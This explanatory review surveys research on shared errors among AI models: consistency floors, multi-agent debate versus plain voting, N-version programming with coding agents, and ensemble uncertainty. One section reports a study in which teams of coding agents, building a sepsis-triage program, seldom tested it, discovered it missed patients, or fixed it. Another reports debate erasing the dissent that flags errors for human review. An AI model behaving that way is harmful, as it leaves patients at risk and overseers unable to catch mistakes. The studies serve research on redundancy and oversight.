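Measuring false agreement normally requires an answer key, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove without one that some false agreement exists. They pair each claim with its opposite, so exactly one is true. For example, they pair "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" with "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". If two models both accept both claims, they have agreed on a false one, even if nobody knows which it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor, because the true rate of false agreement can't be lower.

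In the paper's example, two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. False agreement is therefore 10%, and the consistency floor is 6%. The other 4 shared errors go undetected because at least one model rejects the true claim. If both models accept the claim that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and reject the claim that it is smaller, their answers are consistent and show the same pattern as two correct answers.

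How much false agreement the floor accounts for depends on how the models fail. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' answers as given, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from the models' tendency to say yes to almost any claim. After correcting for that tendency, the range was 30% to 78%. With probes trained on both claims in each pair, which encourages consistent answers, the floor accounted for as little as 5% on one dataset.

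A low floor is therefore not evidence that two models rarely share mistakes. Training a model to contradict itself less can lower the floor without making the model more accurate. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false, but the floor was only 2% to 11%.

The method also requires the two claims in each pair to contradict each other. If both are true, two models that correctly accept them will be counted as sharing an error. The floor is more useful for auditing a system than for catching individual mistakes, because a system that asks one model about both claims can already discard contradictory answers, so a second model adds nothing on those pairs.

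### Why a different family changes so little

Choosing the second model from another family lowers the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but false agreement falls only from 9.8% to 8.9%. False agreement falls less because only one of the two terms in its formula depends on the correlation.

Suppose each model accepts 21% of false claims, close to the average for that type of probe. If their errors were independent, both models would accept the same false claim 0.21², or 4.4%, of the time. The correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family adds 0.36 × 0.21 × 0.79, or 6.0 percentage points, which brings this false agreement to 10.4%. The correlation of 0.26 between models from different families adds only 4.3 points, for a total of 8.7%. Keeping the same family but lowering each model's error rate from 21% to 18% would reduce false agreement slightly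 more than switching families.

The measured reduction was even smaller, partly because of which models were available. Two of the five families contained only one model each, so those two models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, mixed pairs still had a lower correlation, but the difference in false agreement was 0.9 points with one type of probe and zero with the other.

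Using probes instead of the models' answers made a larger difference, reducing false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. This improvement also came from higher accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers trained the probes, but not the models, on labelled claims.

Model family was an equally poor guide to shared errors in Kohli's panel. On MNLI, the error correlation was 0.44 between the two OpenAI models, but 0.60 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Someone choosing a second model would learn more by testing candidates on a few hundred labelled examples than by comparing their developers. Kohli's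 estimate of the effective number of votes stabilised after about 200 to 300 items.

### Finding the errors that both models accept

When two models accept the same false claim, their internal activity may still contain signs of the error. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on labelled examples to rank the claims that both models' probes had accepted, from most to least suspicious. They scored it by AUROC, here the chance that it ranks a random false claim above a random true one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

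On new claims from the dataset it was trained on, the detector scored 0.82 with one type of probe and 0.73 with the other. On unseen datasets, the scores fell to between 0.64 and 0.66. For one set of simple factual claims, checking the top tenth of the detector's ranking found 78% of the false agreements when the detector had been trained on similar claims, but 38% when trained on other datasets. On unfamiliar data the detector sometimes did worse than guessing, which would have misled a reviewer about which claims to check first.

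The second model was unnecessary for this task, because a detector that used only the better model's activity did slightly better than one that used both. The strongest results came from a more accurate type of probe. When Gorbett and colleagues used its scores to rank the claims that the weaker type had accepted, AUROC rose to 0.90.

A simpler method, which needs no examples of false agreement, sends a reviewer the claims that the less confident of the two probes only just accepted. It scored 0.77 with the stronger type of probe and 0.71 with the weaker. When it selected a tenth of the accepted claims for review, about 23% of them were false, compared with 10% in a random selection. The probes still need labelled claims for training and access to the models' internal activity, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

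## Does discussion between agents correct shared mistakes?

A vote counts answers but not the reasons for them. In Kohli's panel, the other judges sometimes outvoted one that had the right answer. If the judges had explained their answers to one another, that judge might have persuaded the rest.

### How a debate works

Yilun Du and colleagues proposed the standard procedure for debates between language models in 2023. Each agent first answers the question alone. In the next round, each agent receives the question again, along with the other agents' answers and reasoning, and writes a new answer. After a fixed number of rounds, or once all the agents agree, the most common answer becomes the final answer.

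Unlike voting, debate could let a minority with a sound argument win, since checking a line of reasoning is often easier than finding it. Debate could also lead the agents to an answer that none of them gave at first, so the all-wrong rate β doesn't limit their accuracy. But both require agents to respond to the quality of an argument, not just the number of agents on each side.

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, ran this procedure for ten rounds with six copies of GPT-3.5. On arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 53% for a single copy to 88%. On questions that invite popular misconceptions, where shared mistakes are most likely, it rose only from 61% to 63%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of discussion, because a debate also ends in a vote, which could raise accuracy on its own.

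### Debate against a plain vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects by also taking a vote before any discussion. They used five copies of a small model and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
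| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

One arithmetic test accounts for all of Qwen's loss after two rounds. On that test, the plain vote was right 99% of the time and the debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the plain vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. Without the arithmetic test, Llama's debates were still about 2.5 points behind the vote. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, tried five other debate procedures on nine benchmarks and found that none consistently beat simpler methods that use a single agent.

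### Why beliefs need not move towards the truth

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model that resembles drawing balls from an urn. Suppose an agent's urn holds two balls marked 1932, the year the bridge opened, and three marked 1931. The agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it is right 40% of the time. It then reads five answers and adds a matching ball for each. If all the agents hold the same beliefs, on average two of the five new balls will be marked 1932. The urn then holds an average of four balls marked 1932 out of ten, so the agent's chance of being right is still 40% on average.

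Such a process is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. The proof assumes that each agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief among the agents whose answers it reads. It also assumes that a good argument adds one ball, just like a bad one. The theorem therefore assumes, rather than shows, that agents ignore the quality of arguments. The average accuracy of Choi and colleagues' individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, which is some evidence that agents mostly do ignore it.

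Suppose three of five agents answer 1931 and two answer 1932. In each round, every agent copies one of the five previous answers at random, possibly its own.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of agents that are right | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that the majority is right | 0% | 31.7% | 36.5% |
| Chance that all five agree | 0% | 8.8% | 24.9% |

The group sometimes moves away from its wrong majority answer, but only by chance. If three agents start with the right answer instead, the same rule lowers the chance of a right majority from 100% to 68.3% after one round and 63.5% after two. Under a stricter rule, where every agent adopts the most common answer, all five agents say 1931 after one round, and the second round changes nothing.

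Copying usually does more harm than good when agents are right more often than wrong. If five independent agents are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 94.2% of the time. After one round of random copying this falls to 87.0%, after two rounds to 83.4%, and once everyone agrees, to 80%. Each agent is as accurate as before, but their errors are now correlated, so the vote cancels fewer of them. This could explain why a plain vote did better than a long debate.

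Agents produce right answers during debates but then abandon them. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from giving up a right answer, Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds reached 82.9%, well above the plain vote. Real systems have no answer key, and two rules that used the majority's answer instead improved on ordinary debate, but neither beat the plain vote on average.

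### When the agents share a misconception

Estornell and Liu's theory gives a different reason to expect that discussion may fail to correct shared mistakes. In their model, an agent judges which underlying idea best explains both the question and the answers it has read, so every answer shifts the odds. Suppose the question alone makes an agent consider 1932 four times as likely as 1931, and each answer it reads doubles the odds of the year stated in that answer. After reading two answers of 1932 and seven of 1931, the agent considers 1931 eight times as likely as 1932.

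Seven agents may give the same answer because they all learned it from the same copied web page, so it is a mistake to treat their answers as independent evidence. Estornell and Liu prove that, in their theoretical model, the agents' expected accuracy falls as more of them share a misconception. They also showed real language models eleven answers each, varying how many gave a randomly chosen target answer. The more often the target appeared, the more likely the model was to repeat it.

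The proposed remedy edits the answers between rounds by removing near-duplicates, keeping the answers most relevant to the question, and having a model list and refute the misconceptions in them. This raised the accuracy of the six GPT-3.5 agents on the misconception questions from 63% to 69%. The refutation step still needs a model that can recognise the misconception.

### Discussion among different models

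*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reports that a group is less likely to settle on a biased answer when it mixes different models. But Estornell and Liu tested three mixed teams on four benchmarks, and ordinary debate in a mixed team did not beat the better of the two single-model teams in any of the twelve cases. On the misconception questions, six copies of GPT-3.5 scored 63%, six copies of Llama 3 scored 55%, and a team with three of each scored 56%. The models differed a lot in ability, so this is weak evidence against mixing equally capable models.

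In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models, each from a different provider, judged whether computer programs were correct, first alone and then after reading one another's verdicts and short excerpts of reasoning. After one round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3% followed the majority the model had been shown.

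Very little of this agreement came from persuasion. Asking the judges to reconsider without showing them the other verdicts produced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity. Showing them the real verdicts without reasons produced 91.5% of it, and showing them random verdicts with made-up justifications produced 69%. These figures cover only the roughly half of the programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict, and those programs were easier than average.

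Discussion also removed disagreement that could have warned of errors. Before the discussion, at least one judge had dissented on about two thirds of the panel's wrong decisions. After three rounds, every wrong decision was unanimous. A system that uses disagreement to choose which decisions a person checks should therefore record the agents' answers before they talk.

### Debates that do correct mistakes

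Some evidence is more positive. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) tested several openly available models in 6,525 debates, each between three copies of the same model. Discussion turned 804 wrong majorities into right ones and 251 right majorities into wrong ones, which raised accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points. This gain is larger than the martingale model predicts.

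Some of these corrections may come from the way the study broke ties. When all three agents gave different answers, the study counted the option that came first in the alphabet as the majority's choice. A follow-up experiment counted ties as undecided. In one part of it, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered 2,000 questions, and debate raised the number of right answers by 81. Majorities that went from wrong to right outnumbered those that went from right to wrong by 35. The remaining net gain of 46 came from questions that started or ended in a tie.

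The same experiment tested whether the agents needed one another by having each revise its answer after seeing only its own previous response. Debate was 1.4 to 4.8 points more accurate than this self-revision across 12 settings when ties counted as wrong. When a tie instead earned the credit expected from choosing randomly among the tied answers, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favour of debate to 0.4 points against it. Much of debate's benefit therefore came from helping agents settle on one answer. Corrections of a wrong majority also aren't evidence that debate repairs mistakes all three agents share, because two agents can form that majority while the third is right.

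### Noticing an error and fixing it

An agent can doubt a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, measured how often agents changed an answer, which they call detection, and how often the new answer was right. They did this for debates and for single agents reviewing their own work. In all 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method that they analysed, most of the new answers were wrong, with shares from 53% to 94%. (An agent can also change its answer by chance, so "detection" is a generous name.)

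Discussion improves accuracy when agents correct more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. This can happen even when most revisions are wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that adding agents or rounds can't improve expected accuracy while most revisions are wrong, but this doesn't follow. When GPT-4.1 debated problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 84% of its new answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. The researchers suggest that much of this gain came from voting, in cases where two of the three agents had already found the right answer.

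Debate helps less when a model already gets most questions right. Nilayam and colleagues repeated Du's procedure on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4.1, and accuracy went from 91.3% to 90.7%. The weakest model they tested, Llama 3.2 1B, fell from 42% to 33% on problems from the same benchmark. Discussion seems most promising for models between these extremes, which still make many mistakes but can recognise a correct solution.

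### Comparing the reasoning instead of counting votes

Yang and colleagues' system for comparing lines of reasoning gives a minority of agents a better chance of prevailing by hiding most of the debate from the judge, which is another model. The system splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, so that the agents' solutions form a tree. Wherever the tree forks, the judge reads the steps before the fork and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the better-supported branch. For example, if three agents agree on how many people are at a party but then disagree on how many slices a pizza has, the judge needs to check only the number of slices.

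Yang and colleagues trained this judge on forks where the more popular branch was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so that popularity would be a poor guide. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, the judge recovered the right answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 6.7% for an ordinary judge that read the agents' full solutions. When the majority was right, the new judge kept its answer 97.3% of the time. At these rates, the judge is more accurate than majority voting if there is at least one problem where only a minority is right for every 24 where the majority is right.

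Overruling a majority is risky without a reliable way to decide when to do it. According to Shu's summary of *Minority Sentinel* (2026), a language model that read whole debates and decided when to overrule the majority was right in only 42.7% of its reversals and lowered accuracy by 1.37 points. A more cautious rule, trained for the task, was right in 81.2% of its reversals.

With the strongest model Yang and colleagues tried, the reasoning tree raised scores on school mathematics by only 0.4 to 0.7 points, because few wrong majorities were left to fix. The tree also doesn't help when every agent reaches 1931 through the same steps, because there are then no diverging branches for the judge to compare.

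### Teams in which nobody checks

Agents that work together can also miss a problem that any one of them would have caught alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases, but also a cost limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose how to balance the two.

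With three of the five models, the team's program caught a much smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. For the other two models, it was 5 points or less.

Another model then read the transcripts of each run. Agents in teams less often tested the finished program on real data and less often discovered that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding in psychology that bystanders are less likely to help when others are present. The table shows how many more percentage points of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, averaged over models, and how much of that gain remains after the researchers account for testing,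 discovery and attempted fixes:

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

This failure came from a lack of effort rather than a shared gap in knowledge. The same model found and fixed the problem more often when it worked alone, so the team's agents were able to do so, but each kept to its own part. A different model in one of the eight coding roles might have done the same. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change anyone's code, helped. The written specification also seems to have helped, but by making each coder more cautious. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably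 bring the team up to the level of the model working alone.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, and the statistical adjustment can't prove that less testing caused the worse results. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, teams again did worse, by 3 to 17 points, but the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. A developer can investigate why a team failed by giving the whole task to one agent on the same model. If that agent catches the problem, the team needs a member responsible for checking. If it also misses the problem, the cause may be a blind spot, which a safety lead running on the same model would probably share.

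## Does redundancy help when agents write software?

Software is a good place to look for shared mistakes because anyone with the right answers can run two programs on a million inputs and count how often both fail. Engineers have done this since the 1980s to test N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from one specification. The programs run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority output.

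The method was expensive with human programmers, so only builders of safety-critical systems used it much. The Airbus A310, for example, had two different programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Coding agents, which write, run and repair programs, can now produce extra versions cheaply.

### Twenty-seven student programs

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986). The program, part of a simplified anti-missile system, took up to 100 radar points, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. One condition was that some set of three points could not all fit inside a circle of a given radius. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight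 and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a separate reference program.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently. Programs from different universities also failed together, so shared teaching can't explain the result.

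Some students had made the same mistake. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. In other cases, unrelated mistakes surfaced on the same inputs. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) explains why this is likely in the launch task. Much of the task is checking whether at least one of several conditions is true. If one is true, a mistake about the others doesn't affect the output, so different mistakes tend to show up on the same inputs, those where no true condition masks them. Bishop suggests that the task may be close to a worst case in this respect.

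Voting still greatly reduced failures. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) calculated from the same data that the average program failed on 698 inputs per million, while a majority vote of three programs failed on an average of 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one input per million.

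### The same task for coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five agent systems: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The systems ran 23 models between them, and each model had to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 combinations. Twelve combinations produced no usable program, five produced programs that crashed, and four produced programs that gave a wrong output in the 200 acceptance tests. The other 48 programs were then run on the million random inputs.

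At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. One very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for much of the overlap expected by chance, so the excess looks smaller than in 1986. The 13 Pascal programs alone had 419 joint failures, compared with 2.7 expected under independence.

The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and that 16 of those 18 failed on no others. The 18 included programs in all three languages and from different agent systems. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent system and 55% of pairs from different systems.

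The programs made the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, a program must find the smallest circle that contains them. These programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is very large, and the program wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

### Which failures the vote removed

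Ron and colleagues then tested every possible group of three programs:

| | One program | Majority vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| No failures at all | 27 of 48 (56%) | 11,844 of 17,296 (68%) |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But more than half of the individual programs also had no failures, including all 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests. Anyone who happened to pick a failure-free program would have had fewer failures than with the average group of three.

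The averages also hide a large difference in how well voting works on two groups of failures. The 419 shared inputs account for 157 of the average program's 387 failures, because 18 of the 48 programs fail on them. Voting only reduces these to 131, since at least two programs in a random group of three have the geometric mistake 31% of the time. Voting removes almost all of the other 230 failures, but about nine tenths of those came from the one very poor program. Without that program, the average program fails 173 times and the average vote 123 times, so voting removes 29% of the failures instead of 66%.

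Voting therefore protects well against choosing an unusually bad program, but much less well against a mistake that more than a third of the programs contain. This is probably why voting helped the students more. According to Bishop, no similar fault appeared in more than four of the students' 27 programs. If four programs have a fault, a random group of three includes at least two of them only about 5% of the time.

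### Was the specification to blame?

Ron and colleagues trace most of the agents' errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation is not convincing for the geometric mistake, because the condition, whether the points fit in a circle of that radius, is clearly worded. It is instead a hard part of the task, where the difficulty function θ is high.

The specification is more plausibly to blame for a different error. It allows programmers to measure an angle in either direction. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but programs must compare numbers to six significant digits, and in borderline cases the two measurements give different answers. Some of the Gemini programs failed for this reason. Knight and Leveson believed that none of the common faults in their own experiment came from an ambiguity, because they had corrected the specification after an earlier project used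 it, but at least one flaw seems to have survived.

In other experiments, the specification was the main problem. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a protection program for a nuclear reactor. Every fault found by running the programs against one another was due to an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. In another reactor experiment, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found overall, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the coding mistakes but few of those that came from the specification, which every team had read.

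If the requirement itself is wrong, all the versions can follow it perfectly and the vote will be unanimous. Bishop therefore suggests that varying the system at a higher level may be better, for instance by giving a reactor a second shutdown mechanism that works differently.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on many more tasks. They used 224 programming contest problems, leaving out those that were too easy or too hard to be informative. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language (Python, C++, Java, C or Rust) and prompting strategy (a plain request, a request to reason step by step, or a request for an unconventional solution). They discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

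A program, or a majority vote of several, counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem. Suppose three programs each fail one of 30 tests. If they fail different tests, the vote passes all 30. If two of them fail the same test, the vote fails it too and counts as incorrect. With randomly chosen failures, all three would fail different tests about 90% of the time. Real programs tend to fail the same ones, so voting gains less. Nogueira and colleagues measure how much of the possible gain remains:

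effectiveness = (vote − single program) / (vote if independent − single program)

Each term is a reliability, the share of cases in which the program or vote is correct. A score of 1 means that voting improved reliability as much as it would have if the programs failed independently, and 0 means that it brought no improvement.

| Versions in the vote | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
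| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompting strategies | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models made the largest difference, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. (Only about 68% of the programs that passed the basic tests also passed all the others, so the 0.88 probably reflects a different weighting or a narrower set of tests.) No combination beat the best single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98. The strongest pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, had a reliability of 0.97.

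The prediction for independent programs assumes that all tests are equally hard, so part of the shortfall may come from differences in test difficulty rather than from similar training.

Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most had the same underlying fault. The task depended on how values were arranged in a grid, and the programs relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions. The same fault can thus affect different inputs in different programs, depending on the surrounding code. Voting can still help in such cases because it only requires that the failures differ.

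### Why one study is encouraging and the other a warning

Ron and colleagues compare the vote with an average program, while Nogueira and colleagues compare it with an ideal vote among independent programs, so the same results can look good by one standard and poor by the other. If the 48 programs in the launch experiment had failed independently, the average vote of three would have failed about 0.3 times per million inputs, so the drop from 387 failures to 131 is 66% of the possible improvement. Without the one very poor program, the figure is 29%, which is below the 43% that Nogueira and colleagues found for three versions. By Ron and colleagues' standard, a vote of five that raises reliability from 0.88 to 0.91 removes about a quarter of the failures, which sounds better than an effectiveness of 0.44.

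The two studies also define success differently. A program that fails on 419 of a million inputs is 99.96% reliable if we measure the share of inputs it handles correctly, as Ron and colleagues do, but incorrect if it has to pass every test. By the stricter standard, voting in the launch experiment raised the share of results that passed every test from 56% to 68%.

The two studies also differ in their tasks and models. Ron and colleagues used recent agents that can run and repair their own code, but tested them on only one task, which has been public since the 1980s and may be in the models' training data. Nogueira and colleagues used a wide range of problems, but some of their models were small or older, and the models wrote each program from a prompt alone. Neither study involved a large piece of software.

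A third study, *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026), used a more lenient definition of success. It paired programs written by 14 models with one another and with old human-written programs, and counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed. The gains in reliability depended on the task, the programming language and the generation settings. This definition suits a reactor protection system, in which either program can trigger a safe shutdown, but it is too lenient for software that must choose between two conflicting answers.

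It is hard to predict whether voting will become more useful as agents improve. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the ten worst student programs from the 1986 data, the advantage of voting rose from 19-fold to 59-fold. In data from a NASA experiment, however, voting generally helped less where single programs were more reliable.

### What tests and proofs add

A test compares a program's output with an answer from another source, such as a hand calculation, while another agent's vote adds only another attempt at the same problem. If the test's answer is right, a program with the geometric mistake fails no matter how many other programs agree with it.

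Tests find a fault only if they include an input that triggers it. A program that fails on 419 of a million inputs has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the acceptance tests rarely caught the geometric mistake. A 95% chance of catching it would take about 7,150 random tests. A tester who thought to try three points almost in a line would probably need far fewer.

When right answers are hard to work out, developers can run several programs on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement. Bishop reports that in a repeat of the three-country reactor project, this method found 31 of 33 faults. It would also have exposed the geometric mistake, because 30 of the agents' programs didn't have it. A disagreement is more useful during testing than in a running system, because a person has time to find out which program is right, even if that program is in the minority.

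In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argue that people who write tests are likely to overlook the same cases as people who write programs. They cite a study in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused programs to fail together. An agent that tests its own program may likewise miss the cases it overlooked when writing it.

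Sion and April tested whether a separate agent writes better tests. They planted 46 faults in three small services and compared tests written by the agent that built the software with tests written by an agent that started fresh. The fresh agent's tests caught more of the faults, although a few had the wrong expected answers. Using a model from another provider brought no further improvement. In this experiment, the benefit came from separating the tester from the builder, not from different training. Planting faults is also a practical way to check tests because it shows directly what they miss.

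Different kinds of checks tend to find different faults. The thesis *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance* compared voting with testing, code reading, automated code analysis and checks that programmers had built into the code. In most cases, only one of the techniques found a given fault. The thesis concludes that voting is no substitute for testing.

Unlike a test, a formal proof covers every possible input. Someone writes the requirement as a mathematical statement, an agent or a person writes a proof that the program always meets it, and a proof checker verifies each step. The checker applies fixed logical rules and isn't trained on web pages, so it doesn't share the agents' misconceptions. It will reject a faulty proof that every agent accepts.

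But the mathematical statement has to be right. Suppose it correctly allows the launch program to report that three points don't fit only if no circle of the given radius contains them. The programs with the geometric mistake violate this condition, so no valid proof exists for them. If an agent with the same misconception writes the statement in terms of the circle through all three points, it may be able to prove a faulty program correct.

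*Galápagos* (2024) combines redundancy with proof. It presents a tool in which a language model writes variants of an existing program, each formally guaranteed to behave like the original. The variants offer some protection against errors in the compiler, which translates programs into machine code, but not against mistakes in the original program, because the guarantee means that every variant has them too.

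Tests and proofs based on a specification cannot show that the specification describes what people need. Sion and April propose that, before an agent writes any code, a person approve a list of what the software must demonstrate, including any open questions about the specification.

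## When does disagreement measure uncertainty?

A system that accepts unanimous answers and sends split votes to a person treats disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Tests and proofs can replace that measure for some software, but they aren't available for most questions people ask agents. Agents can be wrong for several reasons, only some of which make them disagree.

### Calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

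A forecaster is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. It rains on 70% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. A model can be calibrated on one set of questions and overconfident on another.

A calibrated model can still lack information that would improve its predictions. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a 50% chance of heads for every coin. If all the coins are fair, nobody could do better. But suppose half the coins favour heads, the other half favour tails equally strongly, and the model can't tell them apart. The model is still calibrated, because half of all tosses land heads, but someone who recognised the coins could predict better.

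The randomness of a fair coin is aleatoric uncertainty, which more data would not reduce. The inability to tell the coins apart is epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge. Uncertainty about the year a bridge opened is purely epistemic, because the year is fixed and someone could look it up. Researchers usually count ambiguity in a question as aleatoric. The distinction matters for escalation because a person with access to an archive can find the year the bridge opened, but can't predict a fair coin any better than the agent can.

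A language model's probabilities mix the two kinds of uncertainty. In another example from Johnson and colleagues, someone asks a model about digit 5,641 of pi. The model may give the reply "That is 7" a low probability because it hasn't learned the digit, or because other replies, such as saying that the digit is odd, are just as suitable.

### What the spread of an ensemble measures

Researchers often try to measure epistemic uncertainty with a deep ensemble, a method that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017. They train the same network several times on the same data with different random seeds, average the predictions, and use the spread among them to measure uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still describes deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, but adds that their advantage shrinks once the individual members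 are properly calibrated.

Suppose the networks predict how long a train journey takes. Let f be the true average time, σ² the variance of actual times around that average, g one network's prediction, and ḡ the average prediction of all the networks that the training process could produce. A single network's expected squared error is

E[(actual time − g)²] = σ² + (f − ḡ)² + E[(g − ḡ)²]

The three terms are noise, squared bias and variance. The cross terms vanish because the noise and the deviations of g from ḡ are independent and both have mean zero.

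If the journey takes 20 minutes on average with a variance of 4, and the networks' predictions average 23 minutes with a variance of 1, the expected squared error is 4 + 9 + 1 = 14. The spread of the ensemble estimates only the last term. Training a hundred more networks would estimate that term more precisely, but it wouldn't show that all the networks' predictions are about three minutes too high.

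The spread equals the error that averaging removes, by the same algebra as for averaged scores. It may be only weakly related to the error that remains. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, applies this result to probabilities.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations, warns that when ensemble members converge on highly correlated solutions, their uncertainty estimates are narrow even if their shared prediction is inaccurate. Some training methods make such agreement almost inevitable. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) proves that for four common methods, including gradient boosting, the expected squared difference between two independently trained models can approach zero. That difference is twice the variance term of the expected error, so even when it is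 near zero, both models can still have any amount of error from noise, and a shared bias if the method can't represent the truth.

### The same split for yes-or-no answers

For answers that fall into categories, researchers usually replace variance with entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, entropy is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for a 50% chance of each. The split is

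entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members serves as the aleatoric estimate and the mutual information as the epistemic one. Mutual information is the amount by which uncertainty about the answer would fall, on average, if we learned which member's probabilities to use. With two members, the numbers look like this:

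| Members' probabilities of "yes" | Total (bits) | Average member | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100% and 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

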